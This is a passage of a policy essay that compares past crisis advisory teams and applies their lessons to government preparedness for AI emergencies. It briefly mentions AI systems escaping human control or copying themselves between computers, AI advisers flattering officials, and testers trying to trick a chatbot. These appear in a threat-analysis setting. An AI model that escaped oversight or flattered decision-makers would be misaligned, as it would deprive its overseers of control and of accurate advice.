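| British pandemic advisers, to 2020 | Partly | Several from 2003; last big one in 2016 | Nobody (Alice); a board that stalled (Cygnus) | Emergency law only in draft | Good in a crisis, poor between crises | Influenza, or small outbreaks | Late response to Covid-19 |
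| South Korea's disease agency, after MERS | Yes | Tabletop in 2019; real use in 2016 and 2018 | The task force that ran the exercise | Emergency approval of tests | Through the health ministry | Unknown pathogens, but small outbreaks | Approved test 15 days after first case |
| Taiwan's epidemic command, after SARS | Yes | Little public record; real use in 2009 | Not documented | Strong | Health minister in charge | Any epidemic | Seven deaths by June 2020; short of vaccines in 2021 |
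| White House pandemic team, 2016 to 2020 | Yes | Handover session in 2017; health department exercise in 2019 | Health department, which could not direct others | Presidential directive | Good until 2018 | Broad playbook, influenza exercises | Behind the playbook's timeline in 2020 |
| Nuclear crisis advisers, 1961 to 1983 | Partly | Intensive but irregular | The players | The president's own | Close, but presidents seldom played | Broad in 1961, narrow in 1983 | Effect on real decisions uncertain |
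| NEST | Yes | Yes; big ones in 1986 and 1994 | Split between agencies | Disputed in 1986 | Through the FBI and Energy Department | Hoaxes, lost material, stolen bombs | Good at small incidents |
| British bank officials, to 2007 | No | 2004, 2006 and 2007 | Shared by three bodies | None for an insolvent bank | Close | Mostly cash shortages | Five months to nationalise Northern Rock |
| FDIC, to 2013 | Only while banks fail | Simulations from 1999 | FDIC, though slowly | Strong | Seldom needed | Milder crisis than the real one | 489 failed banks handled |
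| New York Fed lawyers, 2008 | Yes | War games, frequency unknown | One editor | Broad but disputed | Direct | Variations on past crises | Bear Stearns loan overnight; no solution for Lehman |

### Patterns and exceptions

The number of exercises explains little about how well a system performed in a crisis. Britain had rehearsed outbreaks since 2003, and its financial authorities had held several joint exercises before the run on Northern Rock. Both systems then failed on problems that had come up in the exercises. The best-documented South Korean rehearsal before Covid-19 was a single tabletop exercise with 22 participants.

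Whether those who found the faults could also fix them seems to matter more. South Korea's task force, the FDIC and the New York Fed's lawyers could correct many of the faults on their own. British health officials, the Treasury and the US health department often needed another department or the legislature to act. Part of this contrast comes from how hard the faults were to fix, since a lawyer can rewrite a draft contract in a day and nobody can expand a hospital system that fast. But easy jobs also went undone, such as the British briefing paper on South Korea, so having the power to fix a fault probably has some effect of its own.

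Legal powers and practice both seem to have helped officials act faster, but it is hard to tell from the cases how much each contributed. British officials had gained both by the time they dealt with Bradford & Bingley. South Korea provides better evidence for practice, because it approved tests for Covid-19 much faster than tests for Zika under the same law.

Most of the groups that did well also used related skills in their ordinary jobs, but so did the airmen at Minot.

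The other columns have exceptions too. SAGE had ready access to ministers in 2020, but Britain still responded late. Congress gave the White House pandemic office a basis in law in 2022, but the office had no staff by the middle of 2025. South Korea had a disaster plan and a crisis division before MERS arrived, but handled the outbreak badly. Conversely, the FDIC had shed most of its experienced liquidators by 2007 and still coped. Llewellyn Thompson, who gave the most useful advice in the Cuban missile crisis, had not been on the list for the Berlin game.

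Some of these exceptions have plausible explanations, such as how recent the FDIC's last crisis was, or Britain's shortage of tests in early 2020. But such explanations are easy to think of once the result is known, and each rests on one or two cases.

### Limits of the comparison

With nine groups and six features, almost any theory will fit some of the cases. Groups also tend to gain several features at once after a bad crisis, so it is hard to tell which of them helped the next time. The results can't be measured on a single scale either. Keeping a virus off an island is a different problem from closing a bank, and a team can look good because its problem was easier.

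The records also cover failures in more detail than successes, because failures lead to inquiries. A team whose advice kept a problem small may have had as many stalled meetings as one that failed, but nobody looked for them. In addition, the accounts of South Korea's laboratories and the FDIC come largely from the agencies themselves.

No case has a control group. For example, we can't observe how Britain would have fared against the same virus if it had finished the Cygnus list. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case ended, and may rate a team's access or authority as weak partly because the result was bad.

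Researchers have studied parts of the question with far more data, though usually in settings some way from a president's office.

### How quickly skills fade

In 1998 the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 articles that tested people on a skill before and after a period without using it. They found almost no loss within a day, but after more than a year without practice, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse. That would put an average trainee at roughly the eighth percentile of a newly trained group. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reviews and extends this work.

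The figure for long gaps rests on very little data, since about half the results covered a week or less and only 2 per cent covered more than a year. Average losses were also larger after one to seven days than after one to three months, presumably because the studies used different tasks. In 2013, Wang and colleagues looked only at skills relevant to work and found a smaller loss of about 0.7 standard deviations after three to six months, but they had no data beyond six months.

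Tatel gathered more than 1,300 measurements from 457 sources. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular use, and speed by about 0.06. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lost half of their accuracy gains from training after about six and a half months, and half of their speed gains after 13. Even in this larger collection, only 14 of 493 gaps between training and testing were longer than a year.

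On these estimates, an exercise every three years would come long after most of the skill was lost. But Tatel studied only skills that involve movement and excluded tasks done just by speaking or answering questions, so the results apply more directly to a NEST scientist working on a bomb than to a virologist advising a minister. Nobody seems to have measured how fast virologists lose the ability to tell a minister what matters. Medical training is perhaps a little closer to advising, since it mixes knowledge with manual skill. Tatel cites a study in which only 5 per cent of medical students could pass a first aid and basic life support test two years after they were first certified.

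People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. In an early study, the psychologist Edgar Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained in 11 days. Another early researcher tested his own typing after gaps of 25 and 50 years, the second time when he was over 80. These tiny studies prove little on their own, but at the FDIC, too, returning liquidators needed less training than newcomers. A list of former staff who are willing to come back may therefore be very useful, provided a crisis leaves time for a refresher.

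The timing of practice matters too. *Distributed practice in verbal recall tasks* pooled 317 experiments on remembering words and similar material. The longer people had to remember the material, the longer the best gap between study sessions was. If the same holds for crisis procedures, advisers would remember them better after several short sessions spread over a year than after the same hours in one three-day exercise like Cygnus. A long exercise may still be the only way to find out whether departments can work together.

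### Do exercises improve the real response?

*What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 86 studies. Participants generally knew more about plans and procedures afterwards and felt more confident. Organisations most often benefited by finding gaps in their plans. It was unclear whether these benefits lasted or improved the response to a real emergency, because few studies followed people for long enough.

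Later reviews found much the same. In *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters*, Pek, Quah and colleagues (2023) screened 5,488 articles and found 20 suitable studies of full-scale exercises. All were observational, so none assigned some teams to exercise and others not to. Only one examined staff actions and patient outcomes in a real event, a school shooting in Colorado six months after an exercise. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) still describe the effect of exercises on real emergencies as an underdeveloped area of research. Only six of the 15 studies they used for advice on designing exercises gave enough information to meet more than half of the relevant quality criteria.

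Part of the problem is that large health emergencies are too rare for researchers to observe many responses, as Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2014) point out in *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*. Planners therefore use exercises as a substitute. A health department can then end up judging its exercises by how well people perform in exercises rather than in real emergencies.

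Health staff in Manchester happened to practise a new plan for sharing out casualties among hospitals shortly before a terrorist attack in 2017. On 22 March, 108 staff, mainly commanders, took part in Exercise Elsa, a tabletop exercise that introduced the plan. A week later, Exercise Socrates tested it in real time by simulating a suicide bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport with 187 casualties. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment.

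*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 86 health staff who had responded to the 2017 terrorist attacks, nearly all of them in Manchester. The 36 who had recently taken part in an exercise felt better prepared by their training than the 50 who had not, with average ratings of 3.61 and 3.06. They rated their own performance during the response only slightly higher, at 4.06 compared with 3.94, a difference that could easily be chance. Ratings of teamwork, communication and equipment also showed no clear difference.

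The interviews are more encouraging because they describe specific changes. Staff had discovered problems with blood supplies during an exercise and fixed them before the attack. One clinician kept operating theatre space free for head injuries, having learned in the exercise that this would save lives. Commanders used the new casualty plan before it was finished because the Socrates exercise had given them confidence in it.

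The study overstates its findings when it claims "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. Its evidence is people's opinions of their own work, and several of the researchers worked for Public Health England, which had helped with the exercises. However, the lack of a clear difference between the two groups is also weak evidence against exercises. The staff worked side by side, and some who had missed the exercises were glad to have colleagues who knew what to do, so both groups probably benefited.

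Weak evidence suggests that people learn more by doing than by talking. Of the 28 respondents who had been in Socrates, 24 thought it had made a difference to their response. Only five of the 13 who had been in Elsa, the tabletop exercise, thought the same of it, and three of those five had also been in Socrates. These numbers are very small, and commanders may have needed different things from nurses. But tabletops are the exercises that senior advisers and ministers are most likely to attend. The attack came two months after the exercises, and one participant doubted that the response would have gone as smoothly after six months.

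### Rankings and reassuring plans

If exercises are hard to evaluate, a government might prefer to check whether it has the right laws, laboratories and plans. The Global Health Security Index scored countries on these in 2019 and placed Britain second. Covid-19 then provided a large-scale test of whether the scores predicted how well countries would handle a pandemic.

The index did badly in its first tests against Covid-19 outcomes. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared it with Covid-19 deaths per million people up to July 2020 and found that countries with better scores tended to have slightly more deaths, a weak correlation of 0.31. The Joint External Evaluation, in which outside experts evaluate a country's preparations, did no better, with a correlation of 0.37. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*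 reached a similar conclusion for the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests of the index found that it failed.

The relationship between index scores and deaths depended heavily on when researchers measured it. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed Britain and the major EU countries for longer. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths.

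None of these correlations isolates the effect of preparation. Countries with high scores are often rich, and rich countries tend to have older populations, more international travellers and fuller records of deaths, all of which would raise the early count. Their wealth could also have helped them later. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* points out that Taiwan, one of the best performers, was not in the index, and that Jamaica and Fiji, which had ranked among the least prepared, had almost eliminated the virus by June 2020.

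This suggests that a minister cannot tell from a ranking whether the country is ready. It does not show that preparation is useless. Politics and gaps in preparation both contributed to Britain's poor response. A 2023 Project Syndicate article blamed a dysfunctional political system rather than a lack of preparedness, but Britain also lacked plans for mass testing and quarantine. Still, an assessor who counts plans would miss a board that has stopped meeting, which was a large part of the problem in Britain.

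The sociologist Lee Clarke had a harsher explanation for plans that look good and do not work. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke called some of them "fantasy documents". The book's examples include plans to clean up enormous oil spills at sea, to evacuate the area around a nuclear power station and to protect civilians in a nuclear war. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials or companies face a danger that they have little relevant experience of controlling.
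2. The public, a regulator or a legislature nevertheless expects them to be able to control it.
3. They write a plan by treating the danger as a larger version of something familiar. A plan for a huge oil spill, for example, may assume that methods used on small spills will work on a much bigger scale.
4. The plan persuades people that experts have the danger in hand, whether or not anybody could carry it out.

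Clarke thought that the planners often believed their plans and were not usually lying. Their belief made matters worse, because a company or government might then take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

Britain's 2011 influenza strategy fits parts of this description, since it extended experience of influenza to cover other pandemics and ministers took comfort from it. But officials had concluded after Cygnus that the country's plans were insufficient. Clarke's argument explains why an organisation might want a comforting plan, but it explains less well why the officials' honest assessment did not reach the people in charge.

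The usual reply to Clarke is that planning has value even when the plan is wrong, because the planners get to know each other. One Manchester responder valued the chance to meet people from other parts of a huge hospital who would normally never see each other. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, a study of exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, also gives this view some support. Countries that had exercised together reported that doing so improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic. But participants rated the exercises lowest for finding important gaps, which is the reason officials usually give for holding them.

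Both views can be right about the same plan. Two hospital managers may meet while working on a bad plan for sharing out patients, then later work out a better one by telephone. But knowing each other would not have given Britain a way to test the whole population, which took laboratories and months of work. Relationships also last only while people stay in their posts.

### How staff turnover wears away an exercise

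A simple calculation shows how quickly that can happen. Suppose everyone in a crisis organisation takes part in an exercise, a quarter of the staff leave each year at a steady rate, and someone who has never been in a similar exercise fills each post at once. Suppose also that people who took part are as likely to leave as anyone else.

After one year, participants hold 75 per cent of the posts, and after three years 42 per cent (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). The average share of posts they hold over a cycle of T years is (1 − 0.75^T) ÷ (0.288 × T), where 0.288 is the continuous rate of leaving that removes a quarter of the staff in a year.

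Relationships are lost faster than individual experience because a relationship lasts only if both people stay. The last column gives the chance that the holders of any two posts both attended the last exercise, assuming people leave independently of each other.

| Time between exercises | Posts held by participants just before the next exercise | Average over the cycle | Chance that two post-holders both took part, just before the next exercise |
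| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 75% | 87% | 56% |
| 3 years | 42% | 67% | 18% |
| 5 years | 24% | 53% | 6% |

The assumption that a quarter of staff leave each year is illustrative but not extreme. About two-thirds of the Trump officials who attended the 2017 pandemic session had left the White House by 2020, or roughly 30 per cent a year. The calculation may overstate how many people are prepared because it counts everyone who attended, and several people at that session remembered little of it. It understates preparedness if departing staff train their successors, or if a stable core of experts stays while more junior people come and go.

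Hallett proposed a British pandemic exercise at least every three years. At this rate of turnover, most people in post just before each exercise would have missed the previous one. The government has promised a large national exercise every year, but it need not be about a pandemic, so pandemic exercises could be more than three years apart.

Yearly exercises would raise the average from 67 to 87 per cent at about three times the cost. Briefing and rehearsing each newcomer on arrival might achieve much of the same gain for less. It would do less to build relationships, unless the people the newcomer would have to call in a crisis also took part.

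### Will voters pay for preparation?

Politicians may see little reward for paying for any of this. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) uses data on federal disaster spending, damage and votes in more than 3,000 American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compares changes within each county, allowing for national swings. The president's party did better where the government had spent more on relief, and an increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

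Budgets followed the same pattern. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of about $3 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Even relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops. Grants to help communities clear debris won none, and a standing team of advisers resembles a direct payment even less than those grants do.

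Healy and Malhotra also estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. This is poor evidence for a bigger advisory team. Statistical uncertainty alone allows for anything from about $3 to $27, and much of the spending went on physical works such as flood control. When they looked separately at programmes meant to improve disaster response, such as training and emergency planning, they found no clear effect on damage. However, they measured damage to property and crops, so any lives saved by better advice would not have counted.

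Gilens, Mendelberg and Short argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024) that voters do care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Respondents also considered imaginary governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention helped a governor's chances 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. A second survey in 2023, when people were thinking less about Covid-19, again found a strong preference for prevention.

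People can support prevention in a survey but forget it when they vote, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballots. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of the 11 disaster prevention measures that state legislatures put to them, or 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent of all measures that legislatures put to voters over a similar period. With only 11 measures, that difference means little, but the votes do suggest that people will pay for prevention when asked directly.

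The two studies are compatible if voters would reward preparation but seldom hear about it. The survey told people exactly what each governor had done. In the real elections, few voters would have known what their county had received for flood planning, but a farmer would have noticed a relief payment.

This is especially hard for advisory teams, which are less visible than a flood wall and often work in secret. Publishing exercise results would make the teams more visible, but it would also expose ministers to criticism for every gap the exercises revealed. Politicians may also misjudge what the public wants. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which American state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

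## What the older cases imply for advice on advanced AI

A government preparing for an AI emergency can copy some of what worked in the older fields, such as assigning each fault found in an exercise to someone who can fix it. Other practices will transfer badly because technical knowledge of AI goes out of date within months and many of the experts work for companies with a stake in the advice. Officials also have no comparable crisis to learn from, and ministers may consult AI systems as well as people.

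### Knowledge that goes out of date

The FDIC could rehire people who had closed banks in the early 1990s because the work had changed little by 2008. An AI researcher who returned after even two years away would have to relearn what the leading models can do and which safeguards still work. Studies of skill decay measure how much people forget, but an AI specialist may forget nothing and still give bad advice because the models have changed.

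Other knowledge lasts longer. Knowing who can lawfully order a data centre to disconnect a customer, or how much technical detail a prime minister can absorb in ten minutes, will probably be useful for years. A sensible team would combine permanent officials who know the government with specialists who rotate in from current technical work, but each rotation breaks some of the relationships the team depends on.

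In AI, even knowledge of the government can go out of date quickly. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government jobs, describes how the US Treasury moved from a minor role in AI policy to a leading one over about six months in 2026. The change followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks the same day. An adviser who had spent the previous year getting to know Commerce Department officials would have needed new contacts.

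### Advisers with a stake in the answer

Most Americans with the right technical skills work outside government, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), which draws on interviews with practitioners. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers to work on the safety and security of AI systems. Many AI experts hold shares or options, so an engineer who correctly advises the government to withdraw their employer's model could lose money. The engineer may also hesitate to blame colleagues, or sincerely overrate safeguards they built.

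Companies also try to influence who gives the advice. Horizon notes that technology executives sit on the president's science council, and that OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency, rather than the NSA, should evaluate advanced models. OpenAI may be right, but its own models are among those the agency would evaluate.

Advisers in earlier crises also had conflicts of interest. Goldman Sachs advised the British Treasury on Northern Rock under a contract with a success fee and did not share its financial models. With AI, though, a few companies control most of the information about what the systems can do and how they fail, so a government that excluded everyone with a conflict of interest would lose the people who know most.

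A government could instead ask the company for facts and ask other people what to do. If a model were copying itself between computers, its developer's engineers would explain what it could reach and how to stop it. Government testers and outside specialists would check the explanation, and the minister would hear about any disagreement and each adviser's interests. A rival company's experts could help, but they might gain from making the problem look worse.

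This only works if some officials can judge the answers. According to the Institute for Law & AI, American policy already requires agencies that use contractors for sensitive work to have enough expertise of their own to evaluate that work and devise alternatives, so that the contractor does not become the real decision-maker.

### No past crisis to study

For experience, AI officials have only the cryptography episode of December 2026 and some partial analogies.

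One of the closer analogies is WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report for the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, describes how it encrypted files at about a third of English NHS trusts. Some trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them in time. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying an internet domain name. In a fast software crisis, advisers may have to reach hundreds of local managers as well as the prime minister, and the solution may come from someone they have never met.

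Many AI emergencies would be familiar emergencies with a new cause. If someone used a chatbot to make a dangerous virus, the government would still need tests, contact tracing and people who understand outbreaks. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tentatively found that governments could use existing arrangements for some biological and cyber scenarios. It also found them less prepared for losing control of an AI system, or for a small group using AI to concentrate power. These findings rest on the researchers' own ratings of 13 of 65 government capabilities, each rated at most twice, so they are little more than informed guesses.

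### AI systems as advisers

An AI system can read thousands of pages of after-action reports overnight, draft options and suggest questions that nobody has asked. If someone had given such a system the report on Exercise Alice, it might have reminded British officials in January 2020 that the exercise had called for work on quarantine.

The blogger bengoldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, hopes that if people and governments everywhere had AI advisers with reliable, shared ways of finding the truth, rivals might reach the same view of a danger and act on it together. The post presents no test results to support this argument, and it lists serious doubts. The advisers might flatter their users or reflect their developers' interests, people might be unable to check whether the advice was wise, and humans might gradually stop making the decisions.

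Checking the advice is especially hard for rare crises. Organisers cannot fairly test a model on the Cuban missile crisis, because its training data includes how the crisis ended. They could write a new scenario and compare the model's advice with that of human experts, but the judges still would not know what would have happened if the advice had been followed. Flattery is easier to test. An official playing the president could insist on something false, and observers could see whether the model objected, as Llewellyn Thompson did when he thought Kennedy was wrong about Khrushchev.

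During an AI emergency, an AI adviser might be under suspicion, or officials might have to switch off the service it runs on. Consulting a second system helps only partly, because models trained on similar material can make the same mistake. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs American security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or secretly alter an AI system they depend on. This helps protect their access to advice but doesn't ensure that the advice is good.

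A cautious government would use AI systems to support named human advisers, keep models from at least two developers on its own computers, and hold some exercises without AI. It would have to pay for secure hardware and for people to check the systems' output. The advisers might lose their skills if they relied on the systems every day, and the exercises without AI would show whether this was happening.

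### Proposals from 2024 and 2026

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to apply emergency planning to AI. It covers three imagined emergencies: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, it examines how the US government would find out and what it could do. The paper makes ten recommendations, and the table compares five of them with what the United States had by December 2026.

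| Recommendation in 2024 | Closest arrangement by December 2026 | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular interviews with AI companies' staff | Voluntary early access to some models | Routine conversations with the people building them |
| Auditors based inside companies | Six companies' promise to hire outside auditors | An agreement to share findings with the government |
| A preparedness unit that alerts national security advisers | The Super Intelligence Force | AI researchers among its members, and an announced crisis role |
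| Response plans with triggers | CISA's playbook for sharing information about incidents | A plan for a model that proves dangerously capable |
| Regular drills | CISA's two exercises in 2024 | A president among the players |

Rules for reporting AI incidents are further along than plans for responding to them. The Future Society's *AI security policy* notes that California, New York and the EU require companies to report incidents, but that the United States has no federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

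Wasil and colleagues cited the White House pandemic office as an example of the government preparing for other threats, but a year later the office had no staff. A new AI unit could also lose its staff, so its designers would need to think about who will still want it after a change of president.

The Chatham House report starts from a bleaker view of international politics. It argues that the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, so binding global rules may become possible only after a crisis. Governments should therefore prepare institutions and agreements they can use quickly.

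Governments could draft treaties in advance, agreeing on their scope and main duties but leaving some parts adjustable. Chatham House cites the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which cut the use of certain refrigerant gases and drew on a text that the United States had helped to draft years earlier. But Kigali amended a treaty that already worked, and no such treaty exists for AI. A draft also cannot remove the disagreements that the Chatham House report blames for the deadlock, such as China's objection to outsiders inspecting its AI models.

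The report also proposes that allied countries' AI institutes form joint rapid-response teams, which looks easier to carry out. The institutes already test models together, and Britain was able to confirm the December 2026 discovery within a day through its link with the NSA.

### Model testers with a crisis role

Chatham House wants AI institutes to have a formal role in crises, with staff placed close to political leaders. The institutes already have agreements with leading AI companies, and they have people who know the latest models. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes something similar for the United States, including rapid risk assessments sent directly to the president.

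Like the nuclear emergency scientists, the institutes' staff would keep in practice through their ordinary jobs. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at Britain's institute trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. Where an institute already exists, the extra cost is fairly small and mainly covers an on-call rota, security clearances and time for exercises.

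Testing a chatbot does not teach someone to brief a minister or keep a hospital running, so the testers would need practice at briefing and colleagues who understand hospitals. Their limited independence is another weakness. Many British staff came from OpenAI and Google, and an institute that relies on companies for early access may hesitate to embarrass them. Political decisions can also move the work to another agency. In June 2026 the American centre's future role was uncertain, and some of its evaluations seemed to be shifting to the NSA. A legal duty to advise in emergencies would help, but it would not guarantee that the institute kept its staff.

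### A reserve of outside specialists

A reserve would let the government call on people who work with the newest systems without employing them all year. The Institute for Law & AI argues that keeping hundreds of specialists on the payroll at competitive salaries would cost too much. It proposes a corps of experts whom officials vet and clear in advance. Members would take part in regular joint exercises and have pay and job protection like those of military reservists.

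Recruiting expert advisers during the crisis would be far too slow. Even the faster federal hiring routes often take three to six months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year. Many AI experts in the United States cannot get a clearance at all because they are not citizens. One exchange scheme excludes profit-making companies. Contracts signed in advance are quicker, but each order under them can still take weeks.

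In June 2026 the White House ordered officials to start setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve within 120 days. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the idea "novel and untested" and predicted problems with clearances, intellectual property and pay. On 1 December the federal personnel office published a draft recruitment website by mistake and soon took it down. According to Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026), volunteers would keep their ordinary jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies. Applicants would need to be citizens with clearances, which avoids the wait for clearances but excludes many of the researchers the government might want.

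Officials said volunteers would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. This rule is sensible for most purposes, but it would bar reservists who work for an AI developer from advising on that developer's model. The government would need a separate arrangement to get facts from the company, or it might depend on the company's competitors. Employers may also refuse to release experts in a crisis because they would need them too.

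The critics worry most that a reserve will replace permanent staff. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists called outside advisers a "band aid" for a government that has pushed out thousands of technology workers. The administration is also hiring, and a two-year programme had placed about 500 engineers in federal agencies by November (Robles 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). These engineers could learn how government works and help it judge what reservists recommend, but their technical knowledge may become outdated, and most will presumably leave after two years.

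### A book of powers and draft orders

A few good lawyers could write an AI version of the New York Fed's Doomsday Book in months and revise it after each exercise. It might contain draft orders to cloud providers, agreements with outside auditors, short public statements, and legal opinions on who can order a company to restrict a model. Much of it would go out of date slowly, because statutes change less often than AI models.

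Such a book could include the US Commerce Department's use of export controls in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to a particular AI model. The department had previously applied AI export controls mostly to hardware such as chips. A record of how its lawyers justified and drafted the order could save their successors hours of work.

A draft order is useless, however, if nobody has the power to sign it. British officials had that problem with insolvent banks in 2004, and the remedy was a new law. Secrecy also weakens this kind of preparation, as it did at the New York Fed, so governments should publish the general legal opinions and keep only the technical details secret.

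### Exercises and unprompted advice

Exercises for AI crises need the actual decision-makers for at least part of the time. Two hours with a prime minister might be enough to show whether the scientists' explanation makes sense and whether the prime minister would do what the plan assumes. Getting those two hours is much harder than running the exercise. Technical staff could rehearse more often, since both the AI models and the people involved change.

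Each gap also needs a named owner with a deadline and the power to close it. If that requires a new law, the owner should at least have to produce a draft. Owners leave, as three successive leaders of the British Treasury's bank team did, so the duty should belong to a post and pass to whoever holds it next. Somebody outside the department, such as a parliamentary committee, should also check progress. The board responsible for the lessons of Exercise Cygnus stopped meeting for a year.

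Advisers need freedom to raise subjects that officials have not asked about. This matters even more for AI than it did for pandemics, because ministers are less likely to know which new AI abilities should worry them. Under the 80/20 rule proposed for British scientific committees, an institute with 100 technical staff would give the equivalent of 20 people's time to its own questions. That would take a lot of staff time away from testing while companies are waiting for results, and ministers could still ignore what the staff find.

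Company employees may have warnings too. In one scenario by Wasil and colleagues, worried staff at an AI developer do not know whom in government to contact. Wasil and colleagues propose a hotline answered by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. Some callers would be mistaken or hold a grudge, and some might be rivals trying to cause trouble, so the people answering would need quick access to testers who could check a claim.

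### Preparing for a policy window

Advisers' work during a crisis can also shape the laws that follow. The political scientist John Kingdon explained in a 1984 book why governments suddenly act on ideas they have ignored for years. In Kingdon's theory, three things develop largely separately:

- People come to see a condition as a problem, often after a disaster.
- Specialists work out proposals, which may circulate for years.
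- The politics change, for example through an election or a shift in the public mood.

A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives supporters of a proposal a chance to bring problem, proposal and politics together. Kingdon called these supporters policy entrepreneurs. Some windows are predictable, such as when a law is due to expire, but the timing of a disaster is not. Attention soon moves on, so people who start writing their proposal after the disaster may be too late.

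In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm applies this to AI as a hypothesis to test. The post argues that people worried about AI should write short proposals now and get to know the legislative staff who will draft any emergency law. Its two main examples broadly support the argument, but both need some correction.

The first example is the $700 billion American bank rescue of 2008. In April of that year, Treasury officials wrote a memo, the "Break the Glass" plan, which set out options such as buying mortgage assets from banks. A shorter, three-page bill followed in September, after Lehman Brothers had failed. Gabsherm seems to combine the two documents in saying that Congress built the rescue around a three-page proposal the Treasury had drafted months earlier. The House rejected an expanded version of the bill on 29 September, and the much longer law that passed on 3 October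 included oversight that the three-page bill had lacked. The Treasury then used much of the first money to buy shares in banks instead of mortgage assets. The earlier work gave officials a starting point, but it did not settle the law's terms or how they would use it.

The second is a 2022 law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. A commission had recommended a reporting law in March 2020, nine months before the public learned of SolarWinds, a major hack of government and company networks. Congress took another 15 months after that to pass the law, and in the meantime a ransomware attack shut down a major fuel pipeline. CISA did not propose the detailed rules until 2024. Having a proposal available when Congress was ready to act was useful, but it did not produce a quick response.

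Both proposals came from inside government or from a commission that Congress had created, as gabsherm acknowledges, so they are weaker evidence about outside campaigners. They were also chosen after they had succeeded. A fair test would also count the prepared proposals that were not adopted after a crisis, and there are probably many.

Policy entrepreneurs can also make poor crisis advisers. Someone who has spent years trying to pass a bill may be too quick to conclude that an event is the emergency it was written for. Chatham House recommends presenting AI crises as shared international threats that require a coordinated response. That could help win support for a treaty, but on the first night officials may not know whether they face a runaway system, a foreign attack or an ordinary fault. The people diagnosing the event should preferably not be the ones promoting a law.

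### Objections to crisis planning

Some people who want stricter rules for AI may fear that crisis planning will take money and attention from prevention. A reassuring plan might also persuade a government to accept more danger, as Lee Clarke argued about oil spills and nuclear war. The older cases suggest that preparation itself more often loses resources, as when planning for a no-deal Brexit displaced pandemic work in Britain. But the AI specialists who would staff an exercise often also test models, so each week they spend rehearsing takes time from prevention. Some preparation also helps prevention, because a tester who knows whom to call can stop a dangerous release.

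A government might also rehearse the wrong emergency, as Britain did with influenza. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Britain's risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and that 12 of the 15 scenarios once used for American national planning were about terrorism. Their alternative is to plan for what the government must be able to do:

1. Take four kinds of threat and describe each with three either-or features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. This gives eight scenarios for each threat (2 × 2 × 2), including unlikely combinations.
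2. List government capabilities, such as restricting a model already in use.
3. For each scenario, judge whether a capability applies, whether officials could use it in time and whether anything could replace it. Then rate how well it would work and how much harm it would do to others.
4. Choose a rule for setting priorities, such as favouring capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire.

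In a small pilot, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. When the researchers counted only measures that would stop a crisis outright, restricting models in use came first. The method cannot reveal dangers the researchers never imagined, but it makes a plan less dependent on a single prediction.

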